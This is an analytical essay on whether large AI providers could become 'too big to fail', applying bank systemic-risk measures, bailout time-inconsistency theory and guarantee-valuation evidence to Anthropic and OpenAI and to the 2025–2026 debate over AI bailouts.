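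Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Its share is larger still in AI coding tools for businesses, where PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts it at 54 percent. That would be 5,400 points on a Basel indicator, although much of that score is due to the small number of competitors. Customers who want a frontier model, one of the most capable available, can also buy from OpenAI or Google, and several other companies offer models that are nearly as capable.

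None of these numbers measures dependence. A company may spend $10 million a year on a model that drafts advertisements and $50,000 on one that checks prescriptions, but only the second would endanger anyone if it stopped working. To judge systemic importance, a regulator would have to know which critical functions rely on each model and how many hours each function could last without it. It would also need to know how many users have tested a fallback on real work, whether the fallback runs in the same data centres as the main model, and how much spare computing capacity rivals have to absorb a sudden rush of customers.

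Banks must disclose much of the information needed to assess their systemic importance. Those with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 of their indicators every year, and the Basel Committee publishes the scores, sample totals and cutoffs, so outsiders can check how the scores were calculated. AI providers have no comparable duty. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing contains a lot about its finances because securities law protects investors, but that law does not require the company to list the hospitals that would have to switch to paper if its systems were shut down.

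### How a collapse would spread through finance

An AI provider can do both financial and operational damage to the economy. The damage is financial when the provider's collapse causes losses for lenders, chip makers and data centre owners, and operational when its service stops and its customers can't work. Banks usually cause both kinds of damage together. An AI provider could cause one without the other, because a new owner could keep the model running while the old company's suppliers lose their biggest contract.

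The financial channel starts with providers' commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, about four-fifths of it from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. Yet many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, though the company is trying to move them to fixed multi-year contracts.

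Unlike a bank's deposits, Anthropic's obligations run for years, but its income could shrink within months. If customers left, creditors would not all demand payment the same day, so officials would probably have more warning than they had with Bear Stearns. Anthropic's commitments, including leases, had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $451.6 billion of that due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. The amount due by then averages a little over $100 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's current run rate, so the company can pay only if it keeps growing.

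Anthropic has a large financial cushion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI looks weaker. Its losses are widening, and it "remains far off from profitability", according to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In Basel terms, these finances affect how likely each company is to fail but not its systemic importance.

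Losses could spread further because the companies in this market own parts of one another. In what people call a circular deal, a chip maker might buy shares in an AI provider, which then spends the money on chips. The chip maker has funded its own sale. If the provider fails, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares and a customer. Amazon is similarly exposed to Anthropic, since it owns part of the company and sells it computing power. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would have to write down those shares and would also lose a data-centre customer.

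Debt makes this more dangerous, because a lender that takes losses may have to stop lending to others. *Anthropic's S-1*, a blog post by the investment platform Augment, describes a plan to raise about $35 billion in notes that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. The chip company Broadcom would support the resale value behind the safest notes. Nobody had publicly confirmed the deal when Augment wrote, but it shows how a supplier can end up guaranteeing its customer's financing.

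Chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh of the asset manager PGIM explained how an OpenAI failure might spread. Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly for fear of being left behind, so they might cut their orders if OpenAI stumbled. Chips would then fall in value, and lenders everywhere would hold less collateral than they thought. This is the fire-sale channel of 2008, with chips in place of mortgage securities. Singh suggested that perhaps half of the investment boom could stop. His estimate is one market analyst's guess, and it depends on rivals deciding that OpenAI failed because demand for AI was weak. If they thought OpenAI had simply lost to better competitors, they might buy more chips to serve its customers.

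The most serious official warning so far comes from the Bank for International Settlements. According to Stanciuc, it believes an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did, because so much of the construction depends on debt and circular deals. She puts the big technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion. She also reports that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record after the company announced $750 billion of AI deals.

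Whether the comparison with 2008 holds depends on who owns the AI debt. The mortgage losses of 2008 did so much damage because many of them fell on institutions exposed to runs. A pension fund that holds a data-centre bond for 20 years can lose money on it without facing a run. Outsiders cannot easily see how much AI debt each kind of owner holds, so they cannot calculate the size of the danger the BIS warns of, though it is plausible. The warning also applies to the boom as a whole, because many lenders could suffer even if every large AI provider survived but built less than planned.

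### How the loss of a service would spread

Through the operational channel, companies with no financial ties to one another can fail at the same time. Suppose three banks that have not lent to one another use the same model to screen payments for fraud. If the model goes down, each bank must either delay payments or let them through unchecked. Supervisors who looked only at lending between banks would miss this shared dependence.

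About three quarters of British financial firms were using AI when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed them for a November 2024 report, according to *The AI Resilience Gap*. General-purpose models of the kind that AI providers sell accounted for about a sixth of the uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous, so most still had a person who might take over. The survey is two years old, a long time in this field, and its percentages of firms and uses don't measure how much damage an interruption would do.

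In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that dependence on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure could be a source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board reached similar conclusions internationally. The infrastructure is even more concentrated than the models. A bank might keep a second provider's model in reserve, but if both models run in the same company's data centres, an outage there would disable both.

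A service can also get worse without stopping. The provider may change the underlying model, or the customer's circumstances may change from those in which it tested the service. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model still answers on time and every monitor shows a healthy service, but its decisions become less and less accurate. Similarly, a bank can be insolvent while it still has plenty of cash. A safety failure may therefore hurt a customer more than an outage would, because harm can build up for months while the service appears normal.

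### How easily customers could switch

The case that AI providers are too big to fail is weakest on substitutability. If a competitor can quickly take over the same work, the failure of even a very large provider would cause little systemic disruption to operations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in a post quoted by Axios, writing that if OpenAI failed, "other companies will continue on doing good work and servicing customers".

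There is evidence for his view. Anthropic's contracts let many customers leave quickly, and the head of one technology company told Axios that the threat of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the AI companies. That threat depends on customers being able to switch. Frontier models also overtake one another often. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of six to twelve months.

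But in the same note, PitchBook argues that switching costs last longer than leads. Programmers have connected Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to the systems that test and release their software, and companies have included it in their compliance procedures. If they replace the model, they must redo this work, rewrite prompts tuned to the old model, reconnect its tools and learn where the new one makes mistakes. A hospital or bank that has certified one model for a sensitive task must also certify its replacement. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said Anthropic needed to integrate itself so deeply that it would be "almost impossible to switch". PitchBook and Rolfes were writing for investors, who benefit when customers cannot leave, and neither measured how long a switch takes. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is better evidence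 of how long it takes than any market share figure.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how long customers have to switch providers. A company that wants a lower price can test a rival for three months, run both models side by side and move one task at a time. After a sudden closure, thousands of companies would have to switch in the same week, all asking the same few rivals for capacity and help. Even a highly competitive market can lack a substitute that is ready immediately. Altman's argument is about gradual switching, but a regulator deciding whether to order a shutdown would be dealing with a sudden closure.

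Computing capacity might be less of an obstacle to replacing a provider than it seems. When a provider closes, the chips that ran its models become idle, and their owners will want to rent them out. A rival could take them over if its own models run on that type of chip and the contracts allow it. Public data isn't enough to tell whether this would take days or months.

Some customers can switch to models that no provider can take away, because companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download and run. These models are a good fallback in a financial failure, since a downloaded model keeps working after its developer goes bankrupt. PitchBook says they have narrowed the gap on benchmarks but lack the integrations and support that large customers pay for. If a model proves unsafe, though, nobody can recall the copies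 already on thousands of computers. If a government shut down a provider's service, the most convenient of its many substitutes could be a model that the government could not shut down.

### Duties that rise with importance

The Basel surcharge grows with the harm a bank could cause, and an AI company's duties could be scaled in the same way. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek took an early step in this direction in 2023, when they argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly. They wanted regulators to hold those models to standards of safety, reliability and interoperability (the ability to work with other companies' systems). They expected strong competition among less capable models, and so saw less need for competition policy there.

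Britain already has a law that could apply to AI providers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and financial regulators can then set rules for its services. *The AI Resilience Gap* cites commentators who expect large AI and cloud companies to be designated. American law has a separate process for designating non-banks. Under both laws a company is either designated or not, whereas the Basel score sorts banks into levels of systemic importance.

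*The AI Resilience Gap* proposes that firms grade each use of AI by how critical the task is and how easily they could replace the model. A firm would then set a limit on how long or how badly the service could fail, and prepare a fallback. A model that summarises meetings would need almost no preparation, while one that approves payments and has no ready replacement would need the most. These grades would capture dependence that revenue figures miss. But someone would have to combine the firms' answers to discover, for example, that 200 of them had named the same fallback.

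A regulator that wanted to copy Basel more closely would have to change the formula. It would need to measure dependence in absolute terms, such as the number of critical functions without a tested fallback, because market shares don't measure growth in the industry as a whole. It should also drop the cap on substitutability, which is a minor correction for banks but would limit the effect of the most important category for AI.

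The duty would have to differ by type of failure. Extra equity makes a provider less likely to run out of money and gives creditors some protection if it does, but it does not make a dangerous model safer to withdraw. The more important a provider is, the more it should prepare for a safety failure that forces it to withdraw a model. It should keep older versions ready, keep customers' data and prompts in a form that rivals can use, and hold rehearsals in which customers work without the model.

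## Why a promise not to rescue is not believed, and what the implicit guarantee is worth

In 1984 C. T. Conover wished that regulators could close any of the 11 largest American banks. An official who wants to be able to close a large bank can promise in advance not to rescue any, but bankers and their lenders can work out what he will do when one fails.

### A promise worked out backwards

Suppose a government announces that it will never rescue a bank. A bank with 5 of equity then chooses between safe loans, which earn its owners 1 for certain, and risky loans, which earn them 3 in nine years out of ten but lose the bank 25 in the tenth. That loss wipes out the owners' 5 and leaves creditors 20 short. If the bank closes, the disruption costs the rest of the economy another 60. The government can prevent this by covering the creditors' 20 with public money.

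The risky loans are a bad investment because they return an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 25 = 0.2 to owners and creditors together, while the safe loans return 1. The bank may still make the risky loans, depending on who will bear the loss.

Once a bank has failed, rescuing it costs taxpayers 20 and closing it costs the public 60, so the government rescues it. Creditors can foresee this, so they lend at the same interest rate whatever the bank does with their money. The owners can foresee it too, and they choose risky loans because, with cheap debt, these bring them 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 on average, more than twice what safe loans would.

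| Bank's choice | What creditors expect, and get, if it fails | Owners' average gain | Average cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | Cannot fail | 1.0 | 0 |
| Risky loans | Closure | 0.2 | 6 |
| Risky loans | Rescue | 2.2 | 2 |

If creditors expect the government to close a failed bank, they charge enough extra interest to cover their one-in-ten chance of losing 20, which removes most of the owners' gain from risky loans. If the government could bind itself to closing failed banks, banks would therefore make safe loans, and it would never have to let one collapse.

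The promise does not by itself change the government's choice, because a rescue would still cost 20 and a collapse 60. The government might keep its word to protect its reputation, if breaking the promise would encourage enough gambling later to cost more than the 40 saved now. But the ministers in office during a crisis would be blamed for the collapse, while most of the benefit of a tough reputation would go to their successors.

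*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the general argument. Its policymaker is well informed, looks ahead and wants what the public wants. One example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. People know the government will protect any houses built there, so they build, and army engineers then put up dams and levees.

The mathematics needs only two periods. People make a choice x₁ and later a choice x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does. A government that waits until the second period sets π₂ so that

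∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself beforehand would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of expected later policy on the earlier choice. In the banking example, π₂ is the rescue and x₁ is the bank's choice of loans. Once the bank has failed, it has already made its loans, so the government has no reason to consider the term.

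Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Kydland and Prescott also discuss patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but few people would set patent policy on that basis. An inventor has a legal right to enforce in court, whereas nobody has a comparable right to make a government let a bank collapse.

### Failing in company

A bank too small to be rescued alone may still be rescued if many others fail with it. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, showed how this affects what banks invest in. A surviving bank can buy a single failed bank, but when many fail together there are too few buyers, so the regulator finds it better to rescue some or all of them.

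Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If one fails, the survivor buys it cheaply and gains 2. If both fail, the regulator rescues both, which is worth 3 to each bank's owners. If the banks lend to unrelated industries, both fail 1 percent of the time, and each has a 9 percent chance of surviving to buy the other. Each bank's owners then gain 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.21 on average. If the banks lend to the same industry and always fail together, each bank's owners gain 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 on average.

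So they choose the same industry, which makes a double failure ten times as likely without making either bank more likely to fail. They would choose different industries if buying a rival were worth more than being rescued. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones.

Banks can also take similar risks in how they borrow. Short-term debt lets a bank grow faster but leaves it open to a run. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, start from the fact that a central bank cannot aim its broadest tools only at struggling banks. A cut in interest rates helps those banks, but it also finances bad projects elsewhere and encourages more fragile borrowing. Much of this harm is the same no matter how many banks need help.

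Suppose a rescue has a fixed cost of 30 and each bank in distress would cause 5 in damage. The central bank does better to hold back when three banks are in distress, but it steps in when eight are. A bank that relies on short-term debt while its rivals are careful will therefore get no help. If most of its rivals also rely on such debt, it can expect help and caution would only slow its growth, so Farhi and Tirole conclude that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles."

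Banks behaved much like this before 2008. Citibank and the Dutch bank ABN Amro ran off-balance-sheet vehicles funded by commercial paper with an average maturity of less than a month. In January 2007 this paper amounted to 77 percent of Citibank's equity and 201 percent of ABN Amro's. The figures fit the theory, but they do not show that the banks were counting on a rescue. Loopholes in the capital rules made these vehicles attractive anyway, and some bankers may have misjudged the danger.

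### Putting a price on an unwritten promise

The implicit guarantee is not written into any contract, so economists infer its value from the interest rates lenders charge banks. They usually express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with $1 trillion of debt saves $5 billion a year if its interest rate is 50 basis points lower.

Conover's testimony provided an early test. *Estimating the extent of the ‘too big to fail’ problem*, a review of the research by Siegert and Willison (2015), reports that after the *Wall Street Journal* named the 11 banks it thought he meant, their shares rose by 1.3 percent. It also reports that before the testimony, a one-step fall in a bank's credit rating raised its borrowing cost by about 14.5 basis points, whether or not it was one of the 11. Afterwards, the same fall raised the cost by 15 basis points for the named banks and 40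 for the others. Lenders now paid less attention to risk at the banks they expected the government to save than at other banks, as the creditors in the example do.

Such events are rare, so researchers have developed three methods that they can repeat every year.

The simplest method compares the *funding costs* of large and small banks. It is hard to find banks that differ only in the expected rescue. Large banks' bonds are easier to sell, which makes them cheaper to issue, but large banks tend to have more debt for each dollar of equity, which makes lenders charge more. In an unadjusted comparison by the IMF (2014), systemically important American banks paid more to borrow than other banks for most of the preceding decade. When the IMF compared them only with banks that had similar debt levels, they borrowed more cheaply.

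The second method uses *credit ratings*. Some agencies publish one rating for a bank on its own and another that includes the government support they expect. Researchers look up the usual bond yield for each rating and subtract one from the other. Agencies may be wrong about the government's intentions, but if investors trust the ratings, the bank still borrows more cheaply.

The third method compares share prices with the price of *credit default swaps*, which insure a bank's bonds against default. If a rescue saves creditors but wipes out shareholders, share prices reflect only the chance of failure, while swap prices also reflect the chance of a rescue. Suppose share prices imply a 2 percent yearly chance of failure, and bondholders would lose half their money without a rescue. Insurance should then cost 100 basis points a year. If it costs 70, the guarantee is worth 30 basis points a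 year. But the 2008 rescues left many shareholders with something, so share prices may also include part of the guarantee.

Siegert and Willison collected estimates from each method, in basis points:

| Method | Long-run average | In 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to events such as mergers or policy changes | 15 to 32 | 78 |
| Funding costs by size of firm | 30 | over 100 |
| Ratings, using historical bond yields | 0 to 80 | 60 to 80 |
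| Ratings, using each year's bond yields | 47 | 630 |
| Models of default, including swap prices | −6 to 25 | 10 to 350 |

The 630 figure covers four British banks, two of which were already receiving open government support, so it does not measure the implicit guarantee alone.

For the years after the crisis, the IMF relied mainly on ratings and swap prices. It found large differences between regions:

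| Region | Advantage in 2013, basis points | Value to the biggest global banks in 2011–12, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 15 | 15 to 70 |
| Japan | 25 to 60 | 25 to 110 |
| United Kingdom | 20 to 60 | 20 to 110 |
| Euro area | 60 to 90 | 90 to 300 |

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got a less clear result from bond yields. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) compared a banking group with $1 trillion in assets to one with $10 billion and the same level of risk, using 42 statistical models for each year. The larger group paid less to borrow in all 42 models for 2008 and 2009, but more in over half of the models for 2011 to 2013.

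Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, tried to isolate the chance of a rescue by fitting a model of bank valuation to the accounts and the prices of debt, shares and share options of six large American banks. Before the crisis, prices implied about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses if it became insolvent. Afterwards the implied chance rose to around 10 percent and eventually as high as 20 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). The banks' wholesale borrowing, from professional lenders, became about 170 percent more expensive for a given risk of insolvency.

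A small change in the chance of a rescue can have such a large effect because creditors lose money only when no rescue comes. If the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 13.5 percent, their expected loss rises by 170 percent. Even so, the model's estimate of the chance of a rescue still averaged about 87 percent. The study's data end in 2022, as Berndt told the Australian National University, so they do not include the 2023 rescues.

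### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The yearly value of a guarantee is roughly the chance that the bank fails, times the chance of a rescue, times the share of their money creditors would lose without one. With a 2 percent chance of failure, a 90 percent chance of rescue and a loss of half, the guarantee is worth 90 basis points. If the chance of failure falls to 0.3 percent, it is worth about 14 basis points, even though the chance of a rescue is still 90 percent.

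A small funding advantage in a calm year is therefore weak evidence that investors have stopped expecting bailouts. The GAO acknowledged that it could not separate the chance of failure from the chance of rescue. When it recalculated its 2010 to 2013 results with credit risk as high as in the crisis, large banks again appeared to have an advantage. The study by Berndt and colleagues is better evidence of what investors believe, but it depends more on its model being right.

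Estimates of the guarantee also depend on which banks and bonds researchers compare. If investors also expect a rescue of some of the "small" banks, the gap between large and small banks understates the guarantee. Researchers who look only at bonds from a banking group's parent company may miss support for its banking subsidiaries. In November 2013 Moody's stopped assuming government support for the parents of eight large American banking groups, but it still expected support for their subsidiaries' senior debt, which is repaid before other bonds.

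On balance, the evidence indicates that the implicit guarantee was valuable in the crisis and has since shrunk in the United States without disappearing. Nobody can give a single reliable dollar figure for it.

### Remedies

Before 2008 many governments used "constructive ambiguity", refusing to say whether they would rescue a bank. In the example, the owners' average gain from risky loans is 0.2 + 2*p*, where *p* is the chance of a rescue as creditors see it. The gamble beats safe lending whenever *p* is above 40 percent, and at 87 percent the owners would still gain 1.94. To deter the gamble, ambiguity would have to make creditors think a rescue fairly unlikely, but the IMF notes that investors were already paying extra for large banks' bonds.

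A legislature can repeal even a *legal ban* on rescues. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits American authorities from rescuing individual failing firms. Some investors told the GAO that they still expected a rescue if policymakers thought a collapse would do too much damage to the economy, and a few pointed out that Congress could authorise one, as it had in 2008. After the 1991 law restricted rescues, lenders remained less sensitive to risk at the banks named in 1984. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that when banks failed in 2023, American and Swiss authorities set aside their prepared resolution plans and again used public support.

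The Dodd-Frank Act did affect expectations, though. Fitch and Moody's cut the support they assumed in their ratings, both citing the government's new resolution powers as a reason. In the example, a workable resolution procedure reduces the 60 of damage from closing a bank. If the damage falls below 20, the government no longer needs to promise anything, because imposing losses does less harm than a rescue.

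*Higher capital* works even if everyone expects a rescue. If the bank in the example had more than 17 of equity, and a rescue did not spare its owners, they would have so much to lose that they would choose safe loans. Requiring more capital is like banning building on the flood plain, which is more useful than threatening to leave the houses unprotected. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) also argues for regulation where governments cannot commit themselves. Farhi and Tirole would limit short-term debt, because in their model that debt forces the central bank to act.

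Economists disagree more about *smaller banks*. Macey and Holdcroft, in *Failure Is an Option*, favour them because they think politicians facing anxious voters will always rescue a firm they consider too big to fail. If the bank in the example were split into ten and one failed alone, a rescue would cost 2, while closing it might do only 1 of damage because the other nine would take over its customers, so the government could let it close. But if all ten had made the same loans and failed together, the choice would again be between a rescue costing 20 and damage of 60. Farhi and Tirole find no benefit from breaking banks up because in their model the banks get into trouble together.

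A government that cannot refuse to rescue the banking system can still choose which banks to help. *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, a follow-up to the work on herding, proposes lending to surviving banks so that they can buy failed ones. This rewards banks for surviving when others fail, which gives them a reason to take different risks from one another. *Let the Worst One Fail* proposes supporting the best performers and resolving the worst. Banks would then compete to avoid coming last, and the government could carry out its threat without letting the whole system collapse. The scheme requires officials to rank banks correctly during a crisis, but in 2008 they could not agree on whether Lehman was solvent.

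### When a threat is worth believing

The problem illustrated by the game and the flood plain is not specific to banks. Any authority has it if carrying out a threat would do more harm than dropping it, and if the people threatened can see this and act first. A minister who rules out a bailout for AI companies has this problem if a provider's collapse would cost more than its rescue. A regulator who threatens to withdraw a dangerous model that hospitals depend on has it too, but leaving the model running also does harm, which may grow until shutting it down is the less harmful choice.

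## Whether AI companies already have an implicit guarantee

The White House ruled out a bailout for AI companies in November 2025, one day after a remark by OpenAI's finance chief made people think the company wanted one. Since then the companies have grown, the official who made the promise has left office, and members of Congress have started asking for a firmer promise, which, like the first, would apply only to financial failure.

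### The backstop episode

At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing of chips for AI data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the exchange in a letter to OpenAI.

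Such a backstop would be an explicit guarantee. Suppose a lender wants 9 percent interest on a $10 billion chip loan because the borrower might default. If the government promises to repay the loan if the borrower defaults, the lender might accept 5 percent. The borrower would then save $400 million a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk.

Friar soon backed away from her remark, writing on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that she had meant that government and industry should both help build industrial capacity. But in a podcast released on the day of her remark, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort." Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* put the two statements side by side, and together they looked like a request for a bailout.

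According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman recorded the interview on 17 October, before Friar made her comments, so he was not backing her up. He later explained that he meant a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI. On that reading, his remark was about safety failures, not OpenAI's debts.

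On 6 November Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that lose in the market (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. In the same post, which CIOL reproduced, he suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity for their strategic uses.

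David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded that day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place" (Reuters, carried by WMBD Radio). A day later, unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

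Sacks gave a good reason for letting one badly run company fail while its rivals are healthy, but it is a poor reason if investors stop funding the whole industry and several companies run short of money at once. That is when governments have found it hardest to refuse banks. The promise also depended on the people who made it staying in office, and by June 2026 Ma (2026) was describing Sacks as the administration's former AI czar.

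Warren questioned the promise. On 18 November 2025 she asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, whether anyone had prepared "an explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy to make a rescue unavoidable. By late January Sacks had not replied, and she wrote to Altman instead.

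In that second letter, Warren pointed out that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not federal loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole. OpenAI had requested such support on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke. It proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical grid equipment, and asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.

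Warren's letters establish that OpenAI wanted public money to make the building boom cheaper. They are weaker evidence that it planned to become impossible to abandon, because a company that only needed an enormous amount of computing power would have signed much the same deals.

### What a company gains from the impression

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written a few weeks after Friar's remark, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks OpenAI benefited from looking too big to fail, whether or not it ever wanted a rescue. He doubts that a bailout would help the company much, since it might never win back investors' trust, but he thinks the expectation of a bailout helps it right away.

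The first benefit he describes is political. AI developers need favourable decisions on electricity, building permits and copyright, and public opinion is turning against them. A politician who believes that trouble at OpenAI would crash the stock market will be more afraid to withdraw support. The second benefit is commercial. A foreign government or an investment fund worried about a bubble is more likely to sign a long contract if it thinks the US government would step in.

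Both benefits depend on the guarantee staying unspoken, so Leicht thinks Friar's remark was a blunder, not a test of public opinion. The remark forced the White House to refuse publicly, and critics began to read even OpenAI's unrelated proposals as requests for a bailout. Leicht supports public help for the AI industry in general, but he complains that a company angling for special treatment makes that help harder to defend.

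His political argument does not depend on an implicit guarantee in the banking sense. OpenAI could get permits and tax credits just by making officials nervous that it might fail, even if every lender expected to lose money if it did. Evidence of political favour is therefore not enough to show that a guarantee exists.

### The argument in 2026

Stanciuc reported that Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed asked in August whether AI was becoming too big to fail, and that he wanted policymakers to compare AI spending with earlier investment booms. Schmid did not promise a rescue, and could not have, because the Fed's board in Washington decides on emergency lending.

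Meanwhile Trump was considering a closer tie between the government and AI companies. In June he said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the public partners in "this revolution" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill for 50 percent public ownership, which Sacks opposed. In July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Trump told *TIME* in an interview published on 1 October that he would not nationalise the companies, but when asked about taking shares he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic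 and the administration had denied discussing a stake.

Owning shares in a company does not commit a government to paying the company's debts. If OpenAI failed, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose its investment like any other shareholder. But lenders might still take the stake as a sign of support. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had federal charters but no federal guarantee, yet investors lent to them cheaply for decades because they assumed the government would support them, as it did in 2008.

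Thirteen House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution on 29 October against bailing out AI companies (Casar 2026). It opposes emergency Fed loans, capital injections, debt guarantees and use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, Treasury money that officials used in 2008 to guarantee money-market funds. It covers both insolvent AI firms and financial firms that lent to the sector. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and public help would go to workers, pensioners and others hurt by a crash.

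Manríquez (2026) explains in *'Let Them Fail'* why the sponsors wanted lawmakers on record before a crisis. The Fed's board can approve emergency lending with the Treasury secretary, who can also use the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's approval, all without a new vote in Congress. Dodd-Frank bans rescues of single firms, but the Fed can still lend through programmes open to many borrowers, as it did in 2020. The resolution is non-binding, so it would not change these powers. It lapses in January, though Casar wants a vote in the new Congress, where Waters is in line to chair the committee that oversees finance.

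The resolution's wording also leaves a gap, because it opposes rescues of *insolvent* AI firms, and a company asking for help would say that it was solvent but short of cash. In 2008 officials could not settle whether Lehman Brothers was solvent, and an AI provider whose value depends on revenue expected in 2030 would be harder to judge.

AI shares then fell sharply. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Two weeks later Schiff published his *Wall Street Journal* article against a bailout. By 23 November he was planning a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), and he repeated the argument in a video on 1 December.

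Some critics think the bailout has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees, while a covert one helps it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors. They count as covert a large energy and permitting bill that the Senate passed in November, the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in the summer to exempt some data-centre debt from its rules, and a White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists other support, including direct investment, tax credits, faster government adoption of AI and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres.

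Most of these measures are better described as subsidies than as guarantees. A company can get a tax credit or a quick permit whether or not it is in trouble, whereas a guarantee pays out only if the company fails. Subsidies can make failure less likely and show that the government supports the industry, but they don't repay lenders when a data centre goes bankrupt. The exemption for data-centre debt could matter more in the long run. If it spreads the debt to banks and funds that are vulnerable to runs, it will make a collapse more damaging and a rescue more tempting.

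### Lockheed, General Motors and Chrysler

AI providers resemble manufacturers more than banks because most of their customers are not their creditors. American governments have rescued manufacturers too, but Leicht argues that they did so to save jobs in politically important places or to keep something they needed for defence, not because of the firms' size.

Lockheed is one of the defence cases. In 1971 the company, a leading arms maker, was running out of money because of a civilian airliner. Congress guaranteed $250 million of its bank loans, with the Senate approving by one vote. Lockheed later repaid the banks, and the government made a profit on the fees it charged for the guarantee.

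The car makers were a much larger case. By late 2008 General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were nearly out of cash, and no private lender would supply enough during the financial crisis. A rescue bill failed in the Senate on 11 December. Eight days later President Bush offered the two companies $17.4 billion from the TARP money that Congress had approved in October with banks in mind.

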